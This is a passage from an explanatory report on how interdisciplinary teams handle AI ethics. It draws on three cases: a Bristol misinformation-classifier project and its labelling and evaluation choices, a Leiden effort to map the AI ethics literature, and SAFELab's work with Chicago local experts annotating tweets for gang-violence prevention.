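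Fact-checkers write their verdicts in their own words, from "broadly correct" to "pants on fire", so the data scientists had standardised them. Nielsen and McConville labelled 2,500 verdicts by hand and trained a separate model to label the rest. They counted "mostly true" as factual, but "half true" as misinformation because they considered a statement with a significant false part misleading. To reduce the ambiguity, the team also kept only claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous.

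The rule for "half true" is reasonable, but so are the alternatives. An earlier team that Nielsen and McConville cite ignored partly true claims. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 datasets and put such claims in a "mixed" category. Suppose a politician correctly says that crime has fallen but gives twice the true figure, and a fact-checker rates this half true. A platform that hides what its model classes as misinformation might hide the statement if it used the Bristol model, and leave it up if its model had a "mixed" category.

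Leaving out inconclusive and disputed verdicts makes the labels cleaner, but it means the classifier isn't trained on the cases where human moderators probably need the most help. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues warn that omitting ambiguous verdicts can make a model look more accurate while subtly misleading claims go unaddressed.

Verdicts also change. For most of 2020, Western media dismissed the claim that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory. In early 2021 the World Health Organization investigated further, and the fact-checker PolitiFact withdrew its original assessment, calling the claim "widely disputed". During the controversy, Facebook's system automatically labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and the company corrected the label only after the publisher complained of censorship. A classifier trained on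 the 2020 verdicts would keep applying them until someone retrained it.

Fact-checkers also spend most of their time on claims that look false. As a result, about 95% of the claims in MuMiN are labelled "misinformation". In the medium-sized version of the dataset, all 362 claims in Hindi, 115 in Indonesian and 111 in Bengali have that label. A classifier could get every Hindi claim right by treating the language itself as a sign of falsehood, but it would be useless or even harmful to people who post in Hindi.

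Developers often correct this kind of imbalance by adding articles from trusted news sources as examples of factual content. The data scientists decided against this because the added articles would differ from the fact-checked claims in other ways, so a model could learn to tell the two sources apart without learning anything about truth. Later evidence supports their caution. Nielsen and McConville name CoAID and MM-COVID, two collections of claims about Covid-19, as datasets that used this remedy. Thibault and colleagues found that a simple model could predict the labels in both datasets unrealistically well from each one's 40 most frequent words alone. They don't trace the problem to the added articles, but it is the kind of shortcut the Bristol data scientists worried about.

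Thibault and colleagues also asked eight experts whether claims from 29 datasets contained enough information for anyone to check them. "The senator said the earth is flat" does not, for example, because there are many senators. The experts agreed that nobody could properly assess at least half of the claims without searching for further evidence. The Bristol team had hardly discussed this problem. They had mostly discussed who has the authority to call a claim true, but the text of many claims in this field is too incomplete for that question to arise.

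### Testing the classifier

Developers test a classifier on labelled claims that they held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these claims that the model labels correctly. It is nearly useless for data as lopsided as CLARITI's, because a model that labels every claim "misinformation" scores about 95%.

Precision and recall show the problem better, because developers can work them out for each category separately. Precision is the share of the items a model puts in a category that really belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging to a category that the model puts there. The F1-score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

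F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average stays low if either number is low. For 1,000 claims in CLARITI's proportions, the model that always answers "misinformation" gets these results:

| | Misinformation | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that belong in the category | 950 | 50 |
| Claims the model puts there | 1,000 | 0 |
| Correct answers among them | 950 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.95 | undefined (counted as 0) |
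| Recall | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0 |

The F1-score for misinformation is even higher than the accuracy, so a developer who reported only that score would hide the failure, which is visible in the F1-score of zero for factual claims. The average of the two scores, which researchers call macro-average F1, is about 0.49.

Nielsen and McConville reported this average. On the largest version of MuMiN, always choosing the more common category scored about 48% at classifying claims, and their best model scored about 60%. They said the task was hard. The factual claims were probably the main difficulty, because if the best model did as well on misinformation as the model in the table, its F1-score for factual claims was only about 0.22.

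They also chose carefully which claims to hold back for testing. Most researchers in the field choose them at random, so claims about the same event end up in both the training data and the test. A model can then do well by recognising the event. Nielsen and McConville kept whole topics or events apart, because a useful system has to work on news it has never seen. They also tried a random split for comparison. On tweets from the largest dataset, their best type of model scored about 80% with the random split and 61% with the split by event.

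The data scientists told their colleagues that the field had no agreed way of reporting progress, and compared it to the "wild west". Researchers might judge a model for medical misinformation against one for election news, even though the two do different jobs. The social scientists pointed out that a social media company could cite a high score as a reason to employ fewer human moderators. Even a perfect score would show only that the model agreed with the fact-checkers about the claims in the test.

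Accuracy and F1 scores may have become less informative since then. Thibault and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a misinformation detector, with and without web search, and concluded that these scores, measured against fixed labels, are no longer enough to evaluate the leading generative models.

### Anticipating how platforms would use it

The eight months covered only the model's development, so the team had to work out how it might be deployed from what platforms were already doing. Some platforms send suspicious posts to human fact-checkers, while others let software automatically remove them or show them to fewer people. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that these approaches call for different models. If software acts alone, high precision matters more, because nobody will catch its mistakes before they affect users. If people review what it flags, the platform can accept lower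 precision in return for higher recall, since the reviewers can reject false alarms.

A classifier's precision, the share of the posts it flags that are misinformation, may not carry over from the laboratory to a platform. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of misinformation and wrongly flags 10% of factual posts. Among 1,000 claims in CLARITI's proportions (950 false and 50 factual), it flags 855 false claims and 5 factual ones, so its precision is over 99%. If only 50 of every 1,000 posts on a platform are misinformation, the same classifier flags 45 of those and 95 factual posts, and its precision falls to 32%.

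A platform censors someone when it removes a factual post, and when it misses a false one, people go on reading it and may trust it more because they assume the platform has checked it. Companies can dismiss a low error rate as a tradeoff for efficiency and leave the affected users to appeal. Early in the pandemic, YouTube accepted that its software would take down more videos than human reviewers would have.

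Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also consider how the classifier fits into social media companies' business. These companies earn advertising money by keeping people on their sites, and misinformation holds attention. A company might therefore present automatic detection as the whole solution and avoid harder questions about what it promises and who should regulate it. A better classifier would not remove that incentive. This was the social scientists' largest addition to the project's original question, and the one that two data scientists with a dataset could do least to address.

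### What changed and what did not

The team recommended that developers publish a transparency report with every model of this kind. The report would explain how the developers defined the problem and chose the data, and how their values, assumptions, institutions and funding might have shaped the result. The team also advised developers to publish measures of uncertainty, update labels when fact-checkers change their verdicts, and compare models trained on different fact-checkers' labels to see whether political leanings affect the outcome. It recommended making the data collection code public so that others can inspect every decision.

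The released code is the only example in either paper of CLARITI carrying out one of these recommendations. The data scientists would probably have released it anyway. In 2021 they submitted the dataset to a new track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, whose call for papers made accessibility a key criterion and stated that "any required code should be open source" (NeurIPS, 2021). According to MuMiN's *Releases* page, the first public version of the software came out on 8 September. The description of that version on the MuMiN package page mentions the NeurIPS review and already lists the code for building the dataset from scratch. The four did not submit their joint paper until June 2022.

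Nielsen and McConville also wanted the release to let other researchers extend the dataset as it aged and collect more factual claims if they needed them. The meetings may have begun before September 2021, so the discussions could have encouraged the release. But the conference's rule would have been enough reason on its own, even though the paper eventually appeared at a different conference.

The code has also become less useful. Under Twitter's terms, the data scientists could publish only the tweets' ID numbers, and anyone who wants the text has to download it from Twitter. In 2023 the company began charging $42,000 a month for the first tier of access, according to East Idaho News' *This university is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*. Researchers who can't pay can still read the code to see how the data scientists collected and filtered the tweets, but most can't rebuild the dataset.

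The first technical papers appeared without the joint findings. Domínguez Hernández and Owen say this was because the data scientists had to publish before the slower study reached its conclusions. The paper on MuMiN warns that some of the fact-checkers' verdicts may be contentious or wrong, and it names the organisation behind each one. But its discussion of ethics is mostly about the privacy of Twitter users, and it doesn't mention wrongful censorship or the risk that companies will use a high score to justify automation.

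Neither joint paper identifies a change to the classifier or the dataset that resulted from the meetings. "Half true" still counts as misinformation. The split by event and the refusal to add trusted news articles were good decisions, but the papers don't attribute them to the collaboration. Domínguez Hernández and Owen acknowledge that the data scientists had already recognised and dealt with some of the contingencies. The four co-produced the analysis and the recommendations, but the tool remained the data scientists' work.

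### The can of worms

One data scientist asked, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" He and his colleague accepted that the ethical problems were real but thought them outside the scope of a short technical project. They expected that larger and better balanced datasets would eventually make up for many of the tool's limitations. The social scientists argued that more data could not settle whose verdicts should count as true, and that developers should qualify their claims about a model's usefulness.

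The social scientists risked helping people who spread misinformation if the study showed only that fact-checkers are fallible. STS scholars have long argued that facts depend on the people and institutions that establish them, and opponents of vaccination now use similar arguments to dismiss medical evidence. The study could also have made a flawed tool seem more trustworthy because it had been ethically reviewed.

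The four did not resolve all of this, and Domínguez Hernández and Owen argue that they didn't need to. They agreed that misinformation does harm and that automatic detection might help. They also agreed that people who expose a tool's flaws take on some responsibility for what happens next, although no team can fix everything it finds. The transparency reports were a compromise under which data scientists could keep building classifiers but would have to publish the assumptions and limits alongside the scores. The joint paper does much of this for MuMiN, though people who download the dataset may never see the paper.

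Domínguez Hernández and Owen recommend that other teams practise collective self-critique, in which the social scientists examine their own assumptions as well as the developers'. This should stop the developers from treating every problem as technical, and the critics from treating every fact as equally doubtful. It also makes the criticism easier to accept. But the two papers discuss the data scientists' assumptions in detail and give much less space to any that the social scientists gave up.

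They also advise teams to begin with "strategic vagueness", leaving the methods and outputs open until everyone understands the technology, and then to negotiate concrete ones. The vague start made it easy for the data scientists to join without knowing where the work would lead. It probably also contributed to the late findings, since nobody had agreed what the study should deliver before the dataset came out. A team could start this way and still set one deadline in advance, for example by agreeing to add its findings so far to the first technical paper.

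The remaining lesson is to treat co-writing as a research method. Each draft let the data scientists correct the social scientists' account of the technology and gave all four researchers a reason to keep meeting. As co-authors, the data scientists also had to decide whether they could endorse the criticism. They endorsed the conclusion that no misinformation classifier can be impartial or neutral, even though the two of them had just built a misinformation classifier. Domínguez Hernández and Owen knew that, as lead authors, they might misrepresent their colleagues' views, so they left time for objections to each draft.

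They didn't extend the method to their account of the collaboration. Domínguez Hernández and Owen wrote the paper on method by themselves, and Owen had helped develop the responsible innovation framework that the study applied. They report that everyone saw the collaboration as clearly beneficial and that the data scientists were open to criticism throughout. Both statements may well be true, but they come from the two people who proposed the study, and the paper quotes the data scientists only briefly.

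## Interpreting the problem when the disciplines disagree

The Bristol team started out deliberately vague, and its members finished still disagreeing about how to fix the classifier's problems. Many people who write about AI ethics think a team should agree on its terms first, while others think it learns most from arguing about them.

### Whether to define the terms first

In a 2019 speech, Tim Gardam of the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research, said that researchers must define key terms such as consent, bias and privacy, and negotiate the tensions between them, before they can settle ethical questions about data. The same year, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence called for consensus between perspectives within and outside universities. Moats, Holtrop and colleagues discuss both in *Making problems* (2025) and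 find the same assumption that agreement is needed in many other reports on AI.

A team can reasonably assume that it should agree on what "fair" means before starting work. Two people who define the word differently, as ProPublica and Northpointe did, can argue for months about whether a risk score is fair, and a data scientist needs some definition before computing anything.

The philosopher Patrice Maniglier gives the best-developed argument on the other side. He objects that when funders and universities call for research to be organised around shared problems instead of disciplines, they treat a problem as an obstacle that already exists in the world and only needs the right team to remove it. In *Problem and Structure* (2021), he draws on the French philosophers Gaston Bachelard and Gilles Deleuze to argue that thinking starts from problems, and that problems arise where different ways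 of thinking meet. "The fact that we could think differently is precisely what makes us think," he writes. An earlier piece, *What is a problematic?*, distinguishes a question about what something is from a problem, which is whatever makes the answer important to know.

On this view, "What is fairness?" becomes a problem only when, for example, a statistician and a lawyer each find that the other's idea of a fair score leaves out something they consider essential, and have to work out why. If they had adopted one definition at the start, they might never have asked why their ideas differed.

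The COMPAS dispute gives both sides some support. As Maniglier would expect, the disagreement led researchers to a better question, which was whether any tool could meet both standards of fairness. But they could answer it only because they could write each standard as a formula. They needed clear definitions of fairness, though not a shared one. Gardam partly allows for this when he adds that clearer definitions might at least reveal the source of a disagreement.

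Moats and colleagues side with Maniglier but think he neglects the practical work of disagreeing. They borrow two ideas to address this. "Disconcertment", a term from the STS scholar Helen Verran, is the feeling that something is wrong or unsettling. A researcher who feels it about a colleague's method should take it as a sign that they are making different assumptions, and try to identify them. "Care" means looking after the relationships in a team and remembering that a dispute may affect each person differently. A researcher on a short contract, for instance, usually has more to lose from an argument than a professor.

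### Mapping the AI ethics literature

Moats and colleagues tested Maniglier's argument on their own project, an attempt to map the literature on AI ethics and see how disciplines mixed in it. In spring 2020 David Moats, a sociologist and STS scholar, received a small grant to visit Leiden University, where he worked with Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck. Both specialise in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, and had developed VOSviewer, a program that draws maps of research fields. The anthropologist Tjitske Holtrop soon joined them, and the philosopher of technology Francien Dechesne and the STS scholar Judit Varga came later.

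In his first draft of the research problem, Moats suggested that the trouble with AI might stem from collaborations in which some disciplines have influence and others don't. He thought publication data might reveal this. His colleagues pointed out that a paper on AI ethics may not come from a collaboration between disciplines. A computer scientist can consider the ethics of her own work, and a sociologist can criticise a system without ever talking to its developers. Moats realised he had used "interdisciplinary" to mean people working together directly, because that is what STS scholars usually observe. The team left the term open and asked what forms interdisciplinary work took in AI ethics, rather than how to detect it.

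This episode is a reason not to define terms first. If the others had accepted Moats's definition, they would have looked for joint projects and ignored everything else. The discussion also showed that they all cared more about describing the field accurately than about defending a particular theory.

They then had to decide which papers belonged to the field. They searched a database, Microsoft Academic, for papers from 2000 to 2019 with "artificial intelligence" and a word beginning with "ethic" in the title or abstract. They found 1,287, which seemed very few for such a fashionable subject. One member proposed scoring papers against a longer list of terms, but others thought this would impose the team's arbitrary assumptions. Moats wanted to define the field as its members did. Waltman had a similar aim but preferred to start with citations. His method sorted all the papers in the database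 into clusters by how they cited one another, so the team could look for clusters in which the two search terms were common.

Moats read through one promising cluster of 1,743 papers and found broad statements of principle and citations across disciplines, but not the direct collaborations he wanted the search to detect. He felt torn between his own principles, his colleagues' principles and a field that didn't seem to fit either.

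In the end the team went back to scoring, having exhausted the other options. With advice from the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, they drew up a list of 16 AI terms and another of 18 ethics terms, and gave each term between 1 and 5 points. A paper needed at least 5 points from each list. Some invented papers show how the rule works, if a repeated term counts only once:

| Listed terms in the title and abstract | AI points | Ethics points | Included? |
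|---|---|---|---|
| "artificial intelligence"; "ethics" | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| "machine learning", "algorithm"; "fair", "bias" | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes |
| "deep learning"; "discrimination" | 4 | 3 | No |
| "Bayesian", "algorithm"; "risk", "social" | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |

The paper on deep learning and discrimination is clearly on topic but falls short on both lists. The last paper passes even if it only predicts heart disease from patients' social circumstances.

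The rule admitted 5,455 papers, more than four times as many as the plain search. The team was pleased that these included more research on specific applications of AI. But many of the papers hardly mentioned ethics at all, and in others "ethics" referred to a review board's approval for a study of people. Moats and colleagues don't say how many, so it is hard to know how many of the additional papers were about AI ethics. Rejecting a set of papers because it doesn't contain what one hoped to find is also risky. Checking a random sample from each set by hand would have helped with both problems.

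The argument made the team notice whom each search favoured. A search for a popular label like "AI ethics" favours people who promote their work under that label, and may miss those who use less fashionable terms. The team began to ask how to respect the different ways in which disciplines understand the field. They never agreed on how to define a field, but they didn't have to, because they could all work with the same list.

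The third disagreement began when Moats admitted in an online meeting that he could not make a map that "works". Waltman asked what he meant, and Moats explained at a later meeting that he was looking for distinct clusters, which might reveal tensions between approaches, but his maps looked too uniform. Waltman joked that Moats seemed to be looking for controversy, and Holtrop asked whether that meant Waltman was looking for harmony.

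Moats, who had previously mapped disputes on social media, realised he had expected academic papers to show the same kind of confrontation. Waltman concluded from the exchange that he and van Eck used maps to find large patterns, whereas Moats wanted a guide to papers worth reading closely. Holtrop couldn't tell the different kinds of map apart by looking at them. She was at such a technical meeting only because the team had made a point of inviting everyone to everything.

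A few days later, Van Eck returned with a map of the 1,000 most relevant papers. It showed fairly clear divisions between disciplines, so the people supposedly looking for harmony had produced the more divided picture. Both maps may be right, because they show different relationships. Moats had connected papers to the keywords in their abstracts. Van Eck had connected two papers if one cited the other, if both cited the same work, or if the same work cited both. If researchers in different disciplines all wrote about fairness and bias but cited mainly their own colleagues, a keyword map would look uniform and a citation map would look divided. Moats and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but many of the researchers they interviewed said that discussions in AI ethics often stayed within disciplines, even in joint projects.

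The team stopped treating the maps as a way to reveal the field's true shape and wondered instead whether maps could get researchers from its different disciplines to talk to each other.

### Taking the argument to other people

To find out, they held two online focus groups of five to seven people, one on criminal justice and one on radiology. The participants included computer scientists, philosophers, sociologists, anthropologists, a criminologist and a medical doctor. Moats showed them a series of maps and asked what they recognised and what was missing.

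People who saw the maps mostly told Moats what was missing. One person expected a cluster on sustainability, and others couldn't find their own discipline or works they considered seminal. The team was disappointed at first, because Moats had stressed that the maps were unfinished. When the team listened to the recordings again, they decided that the complaints were useful because they showed which disciplines a given database or list of search terms favours.

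The search terms also led to an argument about definitions. One participant recalled asking people how they defined certain overloaded terms. A social scientist answered that they should leave the terms open so that everybody could connect with them, which the participant felt ended the discussion. Another social scientist was annoyed by this description and said that finding out where a term is unclear is part of the process.

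Moats and colleagues conclude that disciplines disagree even about how to handle disagreements over words. They add that settling meanings in advance favours disciplines that reason from first principles over those that build their concepts from cases. That is a fair point, but the two participants' positions were probably closer than they sounded. To find out where a term is unclear, somebody has to ask people what they mean by it, as the first participant had been doing.

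The focus groups changed the team's question again. Participants couldn't see the compromises behind a finished map because it looked coherent, so the team began to ask how to make maps that show the disagreements behind them and invite more than one interpretation. Dechesne, who took part in a focus group before she joined the project, thought the discussion was fairly productive. In workshops she had run earlier, people from several disciplines read articles together and quickly got stuck on details. Her opinion is useful, but she is now one of the paper's authors.

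Moats had tried to provoke a similar discussion before. Moats and Seaver (2019) wanted to know why social scientists' criticisms had so little effect on how data scientists work. In *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*, they describe asking data scientists to analyse a collection of these criticisms with text-analysis tools. The tools included topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, and co-word analysis, which draws a network of words that occur in the same texts. Moats and Seaver hoped to start a discussion about both the critics' arguments and the limits of the tools.

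The title suggests that at least one person suspected a trick. From the responses, Moats and Seaver learned more about how differently the two fields think research should be done than about how to get criticism into data science. They concluded that researchers should study what these tensions depend on, without hiding them or taking them for granted.

The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group with many members at the University of Bristol, considered the exercise in 2022. According to Day (2022), the members saw no obvious way for the data scientists to succeed at the task. Some felt that it overlooked what data scientists do, which is to answer specific questions with quantitative methods. They suggested that reading and discussing the papers might have worked better. Others saw value in the exercise as an early pilot meant to start a conversation.

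Dechesne's experience suggests that reading together is not a reliable remedy either. Whether the project is their own may matter more than what people are asked to do. Waltman and Moats both needed a usable map for their own research, so they had a reason to keep working together when they disagreed about one. The focus group participants could point out the faults and leave. Moats and colleagues also consider this explanation, but note that their own team had much more time to reflect.

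### Changing who does what

A project can give people a stake in each other's methods by having them swap tasks. *Interventions with Data* (Moats, 2018) describes an early attempt, in three workshops that Moats ran in Sweden in 2017. Each was a three-day event similar to a hackathon, where programmers build something quickly, but Moats allowed more time for defining the problem and didn't expect a working product. Most participants thought of themselves as qualitative or non-technical researchers, and he encouraged them to use digital tools. He explains the reasoning for such swaps in *Rethinking the 'Great Divide'* (Moats, 2020): many collaborations keep the disciplines so far apart that nobody has to risk their professional identity.

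The second workshop dealt with stories patients had posted online about British hospitals. One group wanted to know whom the writers held responsible. They planned to use software to pick out the characters in each story, such as "nurse" or "mother", until they read one story closely. In it, a mother described waiting about three hours with a one-year-old who had got hold of a washing tablet. She began by saying the staff were not to blame, then described one frustrating exchange with a nurse after another, and ended by calling the hospital understaffed and overworked. A list of characters would not show whom she blamed.

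The group settled for a rough way to sort stories by how general the blame was. They gave high scores to specific people, such as "the nurse", and lower ones to institutions, such as "the hospital". The scores were arbitrary and could still misrepresent the mother's story, but they suited the group's question better than the website's existing tool, which only rated stories as positive or negative.

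Another group compared 47 stories that mentioned milligrams, as a sign of medical expertise, with 35 that contained "angry" and "nurse". In a word map of the angry stories, "asked" and "told" stood out, though nobody had searched for them. The group wondered who was asking and telling, so one participant went through the sentences by hand. Staff did the telling in 62 of 66 cases in the milligram stories, but in only 36 of 49 in the angry ones, where patients and relatives did the rest. The samples are far too small to show much about hospitals, but the computational tool did help the group find a question that only a human reader could answer. Moats thinks this may work only when somebody present knows the subject well.

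The workshops also narrowed the research questions, which was less welcome. On the second afternoon of the hospital workshop, as frustration set in, a visualisation expert suggested that the group focus on what they could measure, since time was short. Moats had wanted everyone to keep asking what was worth measuring. At a final session, some participants were surprised to see the research questions they had written on the first day. One called the process "funnelling", because the problem had narrowed to fit the tools.

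The same thing happens in AI projects. Moats and colleagues give the example of a team that sets out to improve access to government services and ends up maximising clicks on a government web page. So a changed question may not be better, and a team may not notice the change unless somebody has kept a record of the original.

Participants also fell back into old roles. Many people at the third workshop, on academic rankings, were comfortable with both computational and qualitative methods. Even so, they reported at the end that those who could make visualisations had spent their time demonstrating them while the qualitative researchers read. In his 2020 article, Moats concludes that qualitative social scientists may need to confront some of their own "disciplinary baggage". One example, from the 2018 report, is that qualitative researchers tend to see a chart of a text as competing with reading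 it. He thinks they might object less if they used the chart to decide what to read next.

The Leiden team put some of this into practice. Its social scientists helped design the searches, and its computer scientists helped analyse texts and interview transcripts.

### Teams with a deadline

For most of its members, the Leiden project was a part-time passion project with no deadlines or promised results. By the time of the argument about maps, they trusted one another enough to take some teasing. They were studying a literature, so nobody was waiting for a model or lost a product or a contract when the question changed. They published their account in November 2025, more than five years after the project began.

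Few AI projects are free to change the problem they were set up to solve. The housing office that wanted its complaint letters ranked could accept a better definition of urgency, but probably not a new project on how clerks and tenants talk about urgency. Moats and colleagues advise funders to accept that a team may end up working on a different problem from the one it was funded to solve, which is easier for a research council than for a company or a city.

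Their evidence that disagreement improves questions is also weaker than it looks. At the end of the project, each member listed the moments when it had changed direction and what had caused each change. They did this to test Maniglier's proposal, so they knew what they were looking for. Because they started from the changes, they could have missed disagreements that led nowhere. A fairer test would list every disagreement and count those too. Readers also can't easily judge whether the later questions were better, because the paper deliberately leaves out most of what the project found about AI ethics. The team acknowledges that the disagreements often didn't follow disciplinary lines, so some of the credit may belong to having several thoughtful people work together.

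Still, the project shows that a team can start work without first agreeing on its terms. The members never settled what "interdisciplinary" meant or how to define a field, but they needed some common ground to work together, including a basic familiarity with data and a shared commitment to the case. Other teams may need more. Moats and colleagues cite Wolfgang Kaltenbrunner's study of computer scientists and humanities scholars whose project kept stalling until they explained to one another what they meant by a research question and by quality. They had to understand each other's definitions, which is a weaker requirement than Gardam's consensus.

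A team that builds a model must eventually choose a formal definition, because a program needs a rule for every case. The scored search suggests that a team can do this without agreeing on meaning. The researchers who ran it argued first, then adopted a list they could all work with, while keeping their different views of what the field was. A team with a deadline could do the same by setting a date for choosing the rule and recording the objections, so that it knows what to check later.

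Their advice that teams and funders should provoke disagreements on purpose is harder to accept. They say they did not foresee the disagreements behind the four turning points. Moats got much more mixed results when he set out to provoke discussion among people outside his team, in the focus groups and the exercise with Seaver. The team did deliberately mix people across tasks, which made useful disagreements more likely without staging any. Other teams could easily copy this, since Holtrop needed only an invitation to join the meeting where she asked about harmony.

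## Agreeing on categories and labels with people who know the setting

The Leiden team settled its argument over which papers to include by scoring them against a list of terms. Most classifiers instead learn their rule from labelled examples, so what the annotators know or miss about the people behind the data affects the model, and usually its test as well. If the annotators mistake a song lyric for a threat, such a test will count the same mistake by the model as correct.

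SAFELab, a research group that the social work scholar Desmond Patton founded at Columbia University, has worked on this problem with computer scientists and young people from Chicago. The group wanted to find Twitter posts that might lead to gang violence, so that outreach workers could defuse conflicts before anyone got hurt. Outreach workers in Chicago had asked the team for such a tool, as Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) report in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*.

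### A round of joint labelling

The first round used about 800 posts by Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member, and the people she talked to most. They dated from the weeks around two deaths in spring 2014, first that of a close friend and then her own. Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016) describe the procedure in *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*:

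1. The team hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to read the posts closely. They wrote down their first reaction to each post, its tone, and what the words and emojis meant.
2. A social work professor and two master's students used these notes and a random sample of 50 posts to draft 26 categories, such as grief, threats and money.
3. They tried the categories out on all 800 or so posts.
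4. They returned to the posts they had labelled as aggression or threats and asked why the author had written each one. They looked at what had just happened, who the author's friends were, whether the post was a joke or a lyric, and when the conversation had turned hostile.
5. They relabelled the posts and discussed the results with the data scientists and the Chicago readers. The readers explained expressions the others had missed, and the data scientists asked why a post counted as aggression and not grief.
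6. They merged the 26 categories into aggression, grief and "other", and the two students labelled the posts again.

In the fourth step, the team found that aggressive posts often followed posts about losing someone, so an outreach worker who noticed the grief might be able to help before it turned into a threat. The last step grouped threats with insults, bragging and defiance of authority as "aggression", although an outreach worker would respond to these very differently. Some merging was probably unavoidable, because 800 posts are far too few to teach a model 26 categories.

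Researchers had to work to draw out what local people knew. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes work with two young men who had left gangs and were recommended by a violence prevention organisation. Columbia hired them and gave them tablets. At first they didn't think of their knowledge as expertise, and they left out things that seemed obvious to them. The team had them annotate posts alongside people who didn't know the neighbourhood, which showed the two men what they needed to explain.

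In one post, the writer denied having killed someone's friend, which seemed to refer to a real killing. The two men recognised the denial as a line by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Another post seemed to be about smoking marijuana, but its author had called the drug by the name of a rival he had allegedly killed, which was both a boast and an insult.

Social work students then learned from these interpretations and took over most of the labelling, at 100 posts a week each. Two students labelled every post, and a local expert or an experienced member of the lab settled their disagreements. The local experts also kept labelling a random sample, which was important because they would not otherwise have seen any posts that both students misread in the same way.

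### How local experts and students differed

The lab later tested this on 1,851 tweets with images, from 173 users. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared the labels of two students with those of two black Chicagoans (a community member and an outreach worker). The students had weeks of training. The lab gave the local experts no definitions because it wanted to learn theirs.

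| Share of tweets labelled as | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Local expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Local expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The two groups mostly agreed about loss and substance use but not about aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about aggression, the local experts had seen it and the students hadn't. Hand gestures explained much of the difference. The groups disagreed about 19% of all tweets, but about 42% of those with a hand gesture in the picture. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows support, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows contempt. A gesture in the picture didn't make either student significantly more likely to see aggression. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more annotators from outside the community,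 the usual remedy for unreliable labels, would probably not have revealed the problem.

In interviews, the experts explained other things the students had missed. They identified a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labelled the picture as loss. They recognised a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had died by violence. They also saw less in some pictures than the students did. They considered a raised middle finger neutral, and were much less likely than the students to label a tweet as substance use just because somebody in it held a joint.

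Patton and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap besides knowledge. The experts may have labelled more posts as aggressive because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students had less to fear from a missed threat and may have worried more about reinforcing stereotypes of young black people. The experts, who took about 48 hours on average to label the whole set, admitted that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label. They also disagreed with each other about aggression in 13% of tweets.

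Local knowledge can make a tool more or less likely to flag the people it monitors. It made flagging less likely in the case of the song lyric. But in the image data at least one expert saw aggression in about 24% of tweets, compared with about 7% for the students, so a model trained on the experts' labels would flag many more young people. False alarms are more serious if the police use the tool, because an officer might make an arrest, whereas an outreach worker would lose an afternoon.

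### What the labels did for the classifier

The clearest gain was in a basic tool that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. A standard version for Twitter labeled 81.5% of the words in the Chicago posts correctly. Frey and colleagues report 89.8% for a new version that drew on the local experts' interpretations. The new version was also trained on posts from the same collection, so the gain can't be attributed to the experts alone.

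For the image data, the computer scientists and social workers first had to agree on what software should look for. They went through many pictures together and, for each candidate item, asked whether detecting it would help prevent violence, whether a program could detect it, and whether there would be enough examples. The computer scientists had paid little attention to the extended ammunition clips on some handguns, and were puzzled that people held the guns by the clip. They learned that people were showing off the clip as a status symbol. The final list had nine items, including handguns, tattoos and hand gestures.

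The team then had to combine the four or five people's labels for each tweet into one. It counted a tweet as aggressive if at least one annotator had said so, which gave 457 examples, compared with 185 under a majority vote. Blandfort and colleagues chose the looser rule because social workers would check whatever the software found, and the team didn't want a majority vote to exclude an important tweet.

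When people's annotations of the pictures were used as input, leaving out hand gestures harmed the detection of aggression about as much as leaving out handguns, which supports the local experts' view of what mattered. But the software was poor at finding either gestures or handguns in the Twitter pictures. Even with the best aggression detector, about half of the flagged tweets contained no aggression that any annotator had seen.

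A classifier can also reach the right label for a bad reason. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined an earlier text classifier from the same collaboration, trained on about 4,900 posts. They hid one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell. In more than 10% of the posts it classed as aggressive, the model relied heavily on words such as "a" and "on".

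Experts then marked the words that had made them consider each post aggressive, and Zhong and colleagues trained a new model to focus on those words. In a test, inserting "on" into 800 posts made the new model wrongly call about 23 of them aggressive, compared with 40 for a model of the same design trained without the experts' marks. The average F1-score rose only from 68.0 to 69.8, so a team that checked only that score would have missed most of the improvement.

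While marking the words, the experts also changed their minds about 39 of the 329 posts labelled as aggression. In one kind of difficult case, a post cursed the state and the police, but its author was grieving over a loved one's arrest. Zhong and colleagues recorded these doubts but kept the old labels in their experiments to compare their scores with the earlier model's. As a result, the new model was trained partly on labels that the experts no longer trusted.

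### Keeping the tool from the police

In 2016 Patton and colleagues planned to offer their tools to "government and community organizations" working to reduce gang violence. By 2018 Frey and colleagues had decided to share data and methods with community organisations but not the police. They feared that officers would use them for surveillance and arrest even more people of colour. According to Patton and colleagues, misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young black men in New York, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. Outreach organisations also depend on trust, and people would not talk to them if a conversation might lead to an arrest.

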